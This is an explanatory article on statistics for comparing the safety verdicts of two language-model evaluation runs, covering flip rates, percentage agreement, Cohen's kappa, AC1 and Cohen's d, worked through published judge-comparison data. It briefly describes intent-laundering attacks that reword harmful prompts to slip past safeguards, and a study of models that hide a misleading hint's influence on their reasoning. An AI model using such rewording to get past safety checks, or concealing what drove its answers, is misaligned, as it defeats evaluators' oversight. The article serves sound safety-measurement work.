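# Effect sizes and agreement measures for comparing the safety verdicts of two model runs

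## What does it mean for two runs to give the same safety verdicts?

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often the model gives harmful answers. Evaluators send the model a fixed set of prompts, many of which it should refuse, and a person or program labels each response safe or unsafe. The usual summary is the unsafe rate, the share of responses labelled unsafe. Evaluators often repeat an evaluation with something changed, such as the labelling program or the model's numerical precision, and ask whether the two runs gave the same result. They commonly compare the runs using percentage agreement, Cohen's d, token overlap or a chi-squared test. These statistics measure different things, so two runs can look identical by one and clearly different by another. One reason is that "the same result" has at least three meanings.

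### How a response gets its verdict

A verdict is the safety label given to one response. Some evaluations allow two verdicts, safe and unsafe, while others allow three: refuse, partial (the model hedges, or helps a little) and comply. The judge, which assigns the verdict, can be a person, a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot help", or a second language model with written grading instructions. Large evaluations mostly use model judges because reading tens of thousands of responses by hand costs too much.

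Suppose a prompt asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The model says it will not help anyone enter a home without permission, and then explains how a pin lock works. A judge that follows instructions to look for a refusal may well label this response safe, while one that follows instructions to look for any usable detail may label it unsafe.

An unsafe rate depends on both the model being tested and the scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the scorer matters in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five public safety benchmarks and separated each one's prompts from its scorer. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers then labelled the same stored responses. On the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the unsafe rate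 was 97% under the benchmark's own scorer and roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% under the other four.

A configuration is everything that determines how an evaluation runs: model version, precision, sampling settings, serving software, prompt format and judge. A run is one pass of a set of prompts through one configuration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, separates the settings that generate responses from those that score them. It advises evaluators to keep the scoring settings constant in every comparison and to decide case by case how strictly to standardise the generation settings. The guide mainly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the same division applies equally well to refusal testing.

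### Why evaluators compare two configurations

People often compare verdicts to check a small judge against a better one. Operators use small judges in automated pipelines because the largest models are too slow, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) notes. In a typical check, from *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), three stronger judges relabelled the responses to a sample of 500 prompts, and each agreed with the cheap judge, gpt-4.1-mini, on about 98% of them.

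Developers also make the model itself cheaper to run. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory, and a developer who ships the smaller version wants to know whether it still refuses the same requests. Serving software could also affect refusals, because a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the composition of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions and, after a manual review, estimated that about 0.16% of the results involved a genuine change in behaviour. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact software and batch setting that users will encounter.

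Tools around the model can matter far more than that. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that break up a task or pass a model's output through further steps. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. On one set of questions, it lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

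The remaining case is replication, where nobody intends a change. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave one model the same set of school mathematics problems and got scores more than five points apart. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how the teams' code read the answers and how much text it let the model write.

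### Three kinds of sameness

Two runs can match in their text, in their verdict on each item, or in their unsafe rate. An item is one prompt with its response and verdict in each run. The ten invented items below show how two runs can match in one of these ways but not in another. In the original run, items 1, 2 and 3 have unsafe verdicts.

| Run | Responses | Items with an unsafe verdict | Unsafe rate |
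|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Rejudged | identical to the original, with a stricter judge | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Reworded | every response phrased differently | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Reshuffled | new responses | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |

The rejudged run has exactly the same text as the original, but item 4's verdict changed from safe to unsafe, which raised the unsafe rate. In the reworded run, every response is worded differently from the original, but all the verdicts are the same. The reshuffled run has the same unsafe rate as the original, although four of the ten verdicts changed. Items 1 and 2 became safe, and items 4 and 5 became unsafe.

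If every item has the same verdict in both runs, the number and rate of unsafe verdicts are also the same. This is the only implication that holds without conditions. Identical text guarantees identical verdicts only when the judge is the same and always labels the same text the same way, and model judges are not perfectly consistent.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) shows all three kinds in a study of ChatGPT. The study put multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to the same model through the public website and through the API. On the SafetyBench questions, with web search off, 85.9% of answers were correct through the website and 88.5% through the API, a gap of 2.6 points. The chosen answers differed in 10.3% of comparisons. On average, only about 16% of the distinct words in a pair of responses appeared in both. Some of the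 disagreement was ordinary randomness, since asking the same question twice through the same channel also changed the answer in 4% to 8% of comparisons.

The kind of sameness that matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. A laboratory replicating a published unsafe rate may need only a matching rate. A developer replacing a model with a compressed version usually also wants the verdicts on individual requests to match, because users expect the new model to treat their requests as the old one did. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for general benchmarks. Across six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by at most two points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips and recommends reporting them alongside accuracy.

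### The paired table

When both runs cover the same items and each verdict is either safe or unsafe, four counts fully describe how the verdicts compare.

| | Unsafe in second run | Safe in second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in first run** | *a* | *b* |
| **Safe in first run** | *c* | *d* |

This is the paired table. The four counts add up to *n*, the number of items. The unsafe rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* in the first run and (*a* + *c*)/*n* in the second. A flip is an item whose verdict differs between the runs, so *b* and *c* count the flips in each direction. Two quantities follow:

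- flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*n*
- net change = (*a* + *c*)/*n* − (*a* + *b*)/*n* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

The flip rate adds the two kinds of flip and the net change subtracts one from the other, so opposite flips cancel in the net change. The size of the net change cannot exceed the flip rate, and the two are equal only when all flips go the same way. For the original and reshuffled runs above, *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 2 and *d* = 5, so the flip rate is 40% and the net change is zero.

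Cancellation also occurs in real safety data. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared eight small models with their 4-bit versions on 520 harmful prompts and recorded whether each model refused. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-0.5B newly refused 16 prompts and stopped refusing 11 others, so 27 prompts (5.2%) flipped, but the share without a refusal fell by only 1.0 point. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped refusing four prompts (0.8%) and newly refused none, so the share without a refusal rose by 0.8 points. The net changes were about the same size, but the first model had almost seven times as many flips.

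Flips in the two directions need not balance, though. Dutta and colleagues found roughly equal numbers in each direction and attributed this to the structure of their tests. A model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so compression changes the wrong answers more often, sometimes to the correct option. No similar mechanism forces a balance between refusing and complying. In SmolLM2-1.7B, another model that Abbas and colleagues tested, quantization removed 121 refusals and added 25.

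The table requires paired data, which are records that link the two verdicts on each item. Data are unpaired when the runs used different prompts or when only the totals survive. Published results often give only totals. For example, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests was 94.67% through the programming interface without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and 99.53% on the consumer site, which has one. The net change in the unsafe rate is −4.86 points, but the flip rate cannot be calculated from those two figures.

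### A real table of verdicts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides a paired table large enough to try every measure on. Larsen took 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had several small models answer each prompt under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures, which control how random the output is, and five random seeds at each). Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B (judge A) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (judge B), then labelled the responses of two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both judges used the same rubric to label each response as refuse, partial or comply. Larsen dropped 35 responses for which a judge gave no usable label, leaving 35,005.

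If "comply" counts as unsafe and everything else as safe, the verdicts of judge A form the first run and those of judge B the second:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 1,417 | 538 | 1,955 |
| **A: safe** | 1,498 | 31,552 | 33,050 |
| **Total** | 2,915 | 32,090 | 35,005 |

The unsafe rate is 5.6% under judge A and 8.3% under judge B. The net change is +2.7 points and the flip rate is 5.8%, or 2,036 responses. Because both judges read the same stored text, every flip comes from the labelling. Comparisons of two models or two precisions pair newly generated responses to the same prompt, so a flip can come from the response, the judge or both.

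The table depends on the choice to count partial answers as safe. Under that choice, the judges agree on 1,777 responses that one labelled "refuse" and the other "partial". If partial answers counted as unsafe, the two rates would be 13.0% and 19.6%. Practice varies, and Anthropic grades partial help as harmful in its newer tests of multi-turn conversations about influence operations. Counting partial answers as safe also groups mild disagreements with severe ones, such as the 940 responses that judge A labelled outright refusals and judge B labelled compliance. The reverse happened six times.

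The rows are not independent of one another either. Each prompt occurs up to 40 times, once for every combination of model and sampling setting, and if the judges disagree about one response to a borderline prompt, they will probably disagree about others. The counts are accurate for these responses, but they provide less evidence about other prompts than counts from 35,005 separate prompts would.

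The example also shows how much information pairing adds. If Larsen had published only the two unsafe rates, the judges' unsafe verdicts could have overlapped completely, partly or not at all, and the flip rate could have been anywhere from 2.7% to 13.9%.

Other papers use "flip rate" for other quantities. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) counts only changes from refusal to compliance, and its main figure divides them by the number of prompts refused at first. That is *c*/(*c* + *d*) in the notation above, or 4.5% for the two judges. Larsen's own flip rate is the share of prompts whose verdict changes at least once across all 20 sampling settings. It ranges from 18% to 28% depending on the model, and is higher than a rate for two runs because each prompt has many more chances to change.

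### The four measures

Each of the usual statistics takes something different from a pair of runs.

- Percentage agreement is the share of items with the same verdict in both runs, (*a* + *d*)/*n*, and answers the question "how often do the runs label an item alike?"
- Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which answers "how far apart are the averages, compared with the spread of individual values?"
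- Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that two responses share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in either, and the question behind it is "how similar is the wording?"
- A chi-squared test compares the counts in a table with those expected under some hypothesis, for instance that both runs have the same underlying unsafe rate, and asks "could chance alone plausibly produce a gap this large?"

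## What does percentage agreement show, and when does it mislead?

Percentage agreement, (*a* + *d*)/*n* in the paired table, is one minus the flip rate. The two judges in Larsen's data gave the same label to (1,417 + 31,552)/35,005, or 94.2%, of the responses. An operator who plans to replace judge A with judge B needs only this number to work out how many of these verdicts would change. It misleads readers who take it as evidence that the two judges pick out the same unsafe responses.

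### A judge that calls everything safe

Suppose a bug makes a third judge return "safe" for every response. Judge A labelled 33,050 of the 35,005 responses safe, so the broken judge agrees with it on 94.4% of them. That is higher than judge B's agreement with judge A, even though the broken judge misses all 1,955 responses that judge A labelled unsafe. When nearly all verdicts are "safe", any judge that nearly always returns "safe" will have high percentage agreement.

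*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook section, gives a smaller version of the same example. Observer A answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects. Observer B also answers "yes" for 20, including ten of the subjects A chose, so the two agree on 80 subjects overall. Observer C answers "no" for every subject and also agrees with A on 80.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a much larger one. A small judge could agree with the large one on nearly four fifths of the responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) more than twentyfold, because it labelled compliant responses as evasive. On one set of responses, the reported compliance rate was 0.0%, although larger judges and human annotators found substantial compliance. The paper recommends publishing how often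 each judge used each label, which takes no extra work and immediately shows when a category is missing.

Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without the unsafe rates. The cheap judge's agreement of about 98% in *Safety Mid-Training* would be impressive if half the sample were unsafe, but if only 2% were, a judge could match it by labelling every response safe.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares two judges' observed agreement with the agreement they would reach if they labelled independently and each kept its own unsafe rate.

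1. Judge A labels 5.58% of responses unsafe and judge B labels 8.33% unsafe. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would be unsafe for 0.0558 × 0.0833 = 0.47% of responses, or about 163. The real number is 1,417.
2. Both verdicts would be safe for 0.9442 × 0.9167 = 86.55% of responses.
3. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 87.02%.
4. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

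κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.9418 − 0.8702)/(1 − 0.8702) = 0.55

Unrelated verdicts would differ on 13.0% of responses, while the real ones differ on 5.8%, which is 55% fewer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The broken judge has a kappa of exactly 0 because its observed agreement with judge A and the agreement expected by chance are both 94.4%.

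"Chance" here is a baseline for comparison, and using it doesn't mean that the judges are guessing. Most of the later argument comes from the fact that different definitions of chance give different coefficients.

Kappa also depends on how the evaluator groups the labels, even when the judges and responses are the same. With all three labels, Larsen reports 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.62. Counting partial answers as safe raises agreement to 94.2% but lowers kappa to 0.55. Counting them as unsafe instead gives lower agreement (92.2%) but a higher kappa (0.72).

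### High agreement with a low kappa

When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even though percentage agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990, and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox. As the other verdict becomes more common, the agreement expected by chance approaches 1. This leaves little possible agreement above chance, so a few disagreements can lower kappa substantially.

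Two judges who each label 95% of safe items and 95% of unsafe items correctly, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. This percentage stays the same whatever share of the items is unsafe, but their kappa is 0.81 if half are unsafe, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives this result in general for raters who err equally often on both kinds of item.

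Kappa becomes unusable when almost all items fall in one category. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judge models decided whether each prompt asked for malicious code or only for knowledge. In one source of prompts, the panel's consensus was "code" for 1,993 of 1,995. The judges' average agreement was 92.5%, but a version of kappa for more than two judges was uninformative because there were hardly any knowledge prompts on which to test them.

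The reverse happens when evaluators check a judge on a balanced sample. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked a judge of unsafe answers against hand labels for 80 responses. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the judge gave two models opposite verdicts, so half of its verdicts were unsafe and chance agreement was 50%. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time, for a kappa of 0.82. Judges A and B agree more often, but their kappa is only 0.55. The two kappas therefore don't show that one pair of labellers is better than the other.

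### PABAK, AC1 and agreement on each verdict

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. The simplest is PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, which keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement to 50% whatever the unsafe rates are. For two verdicts,

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

which gives 0.88 for judges A and B. This is percentage agreement on a different scale, with 50% moved to zero. It carries no further information about the verdicts.

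Gwet's AC1 rests on a different account of chance. Gwet assumes that a rater labels some items at random, when unsure, and labels all the others correctly. Only the random verdicts can produce agreement by chance, and they do so half the time. The remaining problem is to estimate how many verdicts are random. Gwet approximates this by 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two unsafe rates. The quantity is largest when the verdicts split evenly and shrinks towards zero as one verdict dominates. Hence

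chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 6.96%, chance agreement is 12.9%, where Cohen's version gave 87.0%. AC1 is then (0.9418 − 0.1294)/(1 − 0.1294) = 0.93.

The other approach is to drop the single number and report agreement separately for each verdict:

- positive agreement (on unsafe verdicts) = 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 0.58
- negative agreement (on safe verdicts) = 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*) = 0.97

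The two judges issued 4,870 unsafe verdicts between them. Positive agreement is the share of those verdicts that the other judge matched. Machine-learning researchers call this formula the F1 score.

Running all of these measures on the broken judge separates them quickly.

| Measure | Judges A and B | Judge A and a judge that calls everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 94.2% | 94.4% |
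| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Positive agreement | 0.58 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 0.97 | 0.97 |

PABAK and AC1 both rank the broken judge slightly above judge B. AC1 does so because its formula treats any verdict not given at random as correct. A judge that always returns "safe" therefore looks like one that almost never gives a verdict at random.

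As unsafe verdicts become very rare, AC1's chance agreement approaches zero, so AC1 approaches percentage agreement (0.93 and 94.2% in this table). Cohen's chance agreement approaches one, and kappa approaches positive agreement (0.55 and 0.58). Much of the dispute over which coefficient to use is about whether the common verdict or the rare one should dominate the score.

In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree about the other seven, so they never agree on a negative. Agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet regards the near-zero value as a failure of older coefficients such as kappa, because the raters agree about nearly everyone. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also found that AC1 stays close to raw agreement when all of the agreement falls on one category. But if "negative" stood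 for "unsafe", the two raters would have issued seven unsafe verdicts between them and agreed on none. Kappa is the better guide in that case, because a safety evaluator would want to know that the raters never agreed on an unsafe verdict.

When 1% of items are truly unsafe, the two imaginary judges with 95% accuracy have a positive agreement of only 0.19, and about 84% of each judge's unsafe verdicts are false alarms. Their low kappa reflects a real weakness rather than an artefact, because judges with a 5% error rate are poor at finding something that occurs 1% of the time.

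Positive agreement is the most useful single figure for a reader who cares about unsafe responses. Its formula leaves out *d*, so adding easy prompts that both judges call safe does not raise it. Adding another 35,005 such prompts to the running example would raise percentage agreement from 94.2% to 97.1% but leave positive agreement at 0.58. However, positive agreement does not correct for chance. Two judges who each labelled 90% of items unsafe at random would have a positive agreement of 0.90, so negative agreement is the better figure when most verdicts are unsafe.

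### Whether to report kappa at all

Two papers omit kappa because their verdicts are skewed, but they report different measures in its place. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote harmful prompts to remove alarming words while keeping the intent. They checked their judge against human labels on 100 responses and reported 90% raw agreement (95% interval 83% to 95%). *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation sets are lopsided by design, reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1.

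*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how models answer users who show signs of psychosis, used kappa because its authors expected an imbalance and considered kappa robust to it. Kappa between the human consensus and each of three judge models was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. Statisticians argued for correcting agreement for chance long before there were model judges. In *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues considered uncorrected agreement inadequate.

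Kappa depends on the unsafe rate, so a kappa from one set of prompts is a poor benchmark for another. But leaving it out because the verdicts are skewed removes a warning when percentage agreement is most likely to mislead. In the *Intent Laundering* experiments, the rewritten AdvBench prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time on average. If the 100 hand-checked responses had a similar mix, a judge that counted every attack as a success would have agreed with the humans on about 87 or 88 of them, and 90% agreement would be only a little better.

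Replacing kappa with AC1 is also disputed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. It also cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who object that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa because it estimates a different quantity under a different model.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa, and the related coefficient Krippendorff's alpha together, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from the effect of a dominant label. Reporting all three is sensible, but publishing the four counts is better because a reader can compute every measure in this section from them.

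### Which way the judges disagree

Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows whether the disagreements run mostly one way. Judges A and B have 2,036 flips. Percentage agreement would be 94.2% whether those flips were split evenly or were all cases that only judge B called unsafe. Kappa would rise only from 0.551 for the even split to 0.556 for the one-sided one, although the gap between the two unsafe rates would grow from zero to 5.8 points.

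*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) provides a real example. Young used several automatic classifiers on 10,276 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards an answer, from 12 open models. In each trace, a misleading hint had led the model to change its answer. The classifiers judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint, which researchers call faithfulness. These verdicts concern honesty about reasoning rather than harm, but the table has the same form. One classifier was a pipeline of keyword patterns backed by a panel of three language models, and another was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

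| Type of hint | Acknowledged: pipeline only | Acknowledged: Sonnet only | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 883 | 2 | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 267 | 52 | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 151 | 297 | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 80.8% | 0.42 |

The unethical and metadata hints have almost the same kappa, even though the pipeline found acknowledgments more often than Sonnet on the unethical hint, by 9.0 points, and less often on the metadata hint, by 9.5 points. Kappa alone doesn't show the direction of this difference.

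The sycophancy row, where the hint is another person's opinion, is more extreme. The pipeline accepted nearly every trace that Sonnet accepted, plus 883 more, so almost all the disagreements run in one direction. Someone who saw only the kappa of 0.06 might conclude that the two classifiers' verdicts were almost unrelated. Young attributes the gap to a difference in standards. If a model writes that a professor suggested answer B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B, the keyword patterns count the mention as an acknowledgment. Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the hint was a *reason* for the answer, and a trace like this fails that test.

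Kappa was close to its highest possible value here. The pipeline found acknowledgments in 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9%, and rates that far apart limit kappa to about 0.064. So a low kappa can come from haphazard labelling or from two consistent judges with different thresholds. Clearer instructions might fix a difference in thresholds but would do less to reduce haphazard labelling.

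The simplest way to show the direction of disagreement is to report the counts *b* and *c*. If one set of verdicts serves as the reference, the two error rates also show direction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judges called 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses hazardous, and explains that its designers tuned the panel to keep the first rate low. An overall agreement figure would not have shown that choice. McNemar's test addresses whether an imbalance such as 883 to 2 could arise by chance.

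### Why "substantial" says nothing about safety

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) list its bands in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* as slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80).

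A "substantial" kappa does not guarantee that a model's labels are usable. Perron and colleagues used a language model to find mentions of particular drugs in child welfare records and compared its labels with a human reviewer's. For hallucinogens, kappa was 0.63, which counts as "substantial" agreement, but only 56.1% of the records that the model labelled positive actually concerned hallucinogens. They sensibly judged the category unfit for use.

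Larsen also describes the three-label kappa of 0.62 as substantial, despite the 940 responses that judge A called refusals and judge B called compliance. The description changes to "moderate" when partial answers are counted as safe, but remains "substantial" when they are counted as unsafe. Authors also use these words inconsistently. *AdversaBench* (2026) calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), which found a kappa below 0.20 for most pairs of four harmfulness classifiers, describes its values of 0.384 and 0.331 as moderate in one sentence and as fair in the next.

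No version of the scale accounts for how serious a disagreement is. Missing a set of weapon instructions lowers kappa in the same way as needlessly flagging a joke. An evaluator who needs a threshold has to base it on the decision at hand, for instance by setting the largest share of judge A's unsafe verdicts that a cheaper judge may miss. Judge B misses 27.5% of those verdicts.

### Putting an interval on agreement

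Percentage agreement is a proportion, so the usual intervals for proportions apply. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly near 100%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports agreement on 49 of 50 items in one validation set, and the formula would give an interval from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. The Wilson interval, which both Larsen and Young use for their rates, avoids this. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

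(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 49 of 50 the result is 89.5% to 99.6%.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Under that assumption, the 35,005 responses in the running example give a narrow interval, 93.9% to 94.4%. But the responses share only 876 prompts. If the judges always agreed on all the responses to a prompt or on none of them, the data would amount to 876 independent observations, and the interval would widen to 92.4% to 95.5%. The correct width is presumably between these two.

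A better method is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws 876 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, recomputes the agreement, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) resamples 162 medical tasks this way 10,000 times, keeping each task's records together. The procedure works equally well for kappa and positive agreement, which lack such simple formulas.

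Intervals for positive agreement are usually much wider because they depend on the number of unsafe verdicts rather than the number of items. A random sample of 100 responses from the running example would contain about six that judge A labelled unsafe. If a human reviewer confirmed four of those six, the Wilson interval for the share confirmed would be 30% to 90%.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by sampling responses separately by verdict, say 100 that judge A labelled unsafe and 100 that it labelled safe. The figures then describe the sample and not the full set of responses, as *Paved with True Intents* (2026) warns about its own judge check. In such a sample, judge B would match about 72.5% of judge A's unsafe verdicts and 95.5% of its safe ones, for an overall agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.68. To recover the 94.2% agreement for the full set, the analyst has to weight the two percentages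 by how often judge A gives each verdict in that set.

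## What can Cohen's d say about a yes-or-no verdict?

Percentage agreement does not show the direction of the disagreements. Cohen's d shows the size and direction of the gap between the two unsafe rates, but not which items changed. It expresses that gap in standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict depends entirely on how common the verdict is, so a rare harm can become ten times as common while d stays in the range that many papers call negligible.

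### The formula and its thresholds

Cohen's d is the difference between two means, *m*₁ and *m*₂, divided by a pooled standard deviation *s*:

d = (*m*₂ − *m*₁)/*s*

*s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes. When the groups are equally large, *s*² is just the average of the two variances (squared standard deviations). If one class averages 74 on a test, another averages 70, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.4.

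Unlike the t statistic in a significance test, d does not grow with the amount of data. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit gives this formula relating the two for a two-sample test: d = *t*√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). A d of 0.11 corresponds to a t of about 0.8 with 100 responses in each group, which could easily be due to chance, and to a t of about 14 with 35,000 in each.

Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Later authors often call anything under 0.2 negligible. The labels come from planning experiments, where a researcher has to guess the size of an effect to choose a sample size. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives similar conventional values for eight standard tests, but Cohen had already warned against relying on them in his 1988 textbook. According to *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, he considered the cut-offs arbitrary and meant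 them as a last resort for researchers whose field offered nothing better.

Papers repeat the numbers more often than the warning. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as guidelines for interpretation but omits the warning. Safety evaluators have a better basis for interpretation, since they can usually say what harm an extra unsafe response would do.

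### Verdicts coded as 0 and 1

To apply d to verdicts, an analyst codes each safe verdict as 0 and each unsafe one as 1. The mean of these numbers is the unsafe rate *p*, and their variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For the two judges in Larsen's data:

1. Judge A's unsafe rate is 0.0558, so its variance is 0.0558 × 0.9442 = 0.0527.
2. Judge B's unsafe rate is 0.0833, so its variance is 0.0833 × 0.9167 = 0.0763.
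3. The average variance is 0.0645, and its square root, the pooled standard deviation, is 0.254.
4. d = (0.0833 − 0.0558)/0.254 = 0.11.

By convention this effect size is negligible, but judge B labelled 49% more responses unsafe than judge A did (2,915 against 1,955). If the same counts came from two versions of a model under one judge, few developers would call the increase negligible.

The mismatch gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. If an update raises a model's unsafe rate from 0.1% to 1%, the variances are 0.000999 and 0.0099, the pooled standard deviation is 0.074, and d is 0.009/0.074 = 0.12. That is hardly more than the value for the two judges, although the unsafe rate has gone up tenfold. The same thing happens in the published Claude Fable 5.1 figures quoted earlier. The unsafe rate was 5.33% through the programming interface and 0.47% on the consumer site, an elevenfold difference,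 but d is only about 0.29 (assuming equally many requests in each setting), which Cohen's labels would class as a small effect.

### Why rare outcomes give a small d

When *p* is small, the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is close to *p*, so the standard deviation is close to √*p*. Lowering a rate from 10% to 0.1% makes it a hundred times smaller, but the standard deviation only falls from 0.30 to 0.032, about ten times smaller. So when both runs' rates fall by the same factor, the difference between them shrinks much faster than the standard deviation it is divided by.

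If the unsafe rate goes from *p* to *kp*, and both are small, the formula reduces to

d ≈ √*p* × (*k* − 1)√(2/(*k* + 1))

For a tenfold rise, the factor multiplying √*p* is 3.84, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives a d of 3.84 × √0.001, or 0.12. The same tenfold rise gives a d of about 0.4 if it starts from 1%, and 1.17 (by the exact formula) if it starts from 5%. For any fixed ratio *k*, d approaches zero as the outcome becomes rarer.

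The threshold for a small effect, d = 0.2, is awkward for safety work. A model that had never given unsafe responses would have to give them to about 2% of prompts to reach it. If the model instead gave weapon instructions in one of every hundred answers, the effect would fall below the threshold.

A second problem is that the result depends on which standard deviation goes into the formula. *Effect Size*, a set of online statistics notes, compares d with two variants: Hedges' g, which corrects the pooled standard deviation for small samples, and Glass's Δ, which uses only the control group's standard deviation. The choice often matters little for test scores, because two groups of students usually have a similar spread, but two runs with different unsafe rates generally have different spreads. In the update example, Glass's Δ is 0.28 with the older model as the control and 0.09 with the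 newer one.

The unsafe rate determines the standard deviation of yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the standard deviation of graded scores contains information that the mean does not. Cohen's d therefore adds no information to the two unsafe rates, and a reader who sees only d can't work out either rate.

### Other measures of the same gap

Several other statistics compare two rates, and the table applies them to four pairs of rates. The first pair comes from judges A and B. The second comes from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation in which two judges labelled the same 2,376 Gemini responses. The first judge found 152 cases of unsafe compliance and the second 413. The last two pairs are invented.

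| | Judges A and B | Gemini judges | Rare harm | Near-even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rates | 5.6% and 8.3% | 6.4% and 17.4% | 0.1% and 1% | 47% and 53% |
| Cohen's d | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cohen's h | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Odds ratio | 1.54 | 3.08 | 10.1 | 1.27 |
| Risk ratio | 1.49 | 2.72 | 10.0 | 1.13 |
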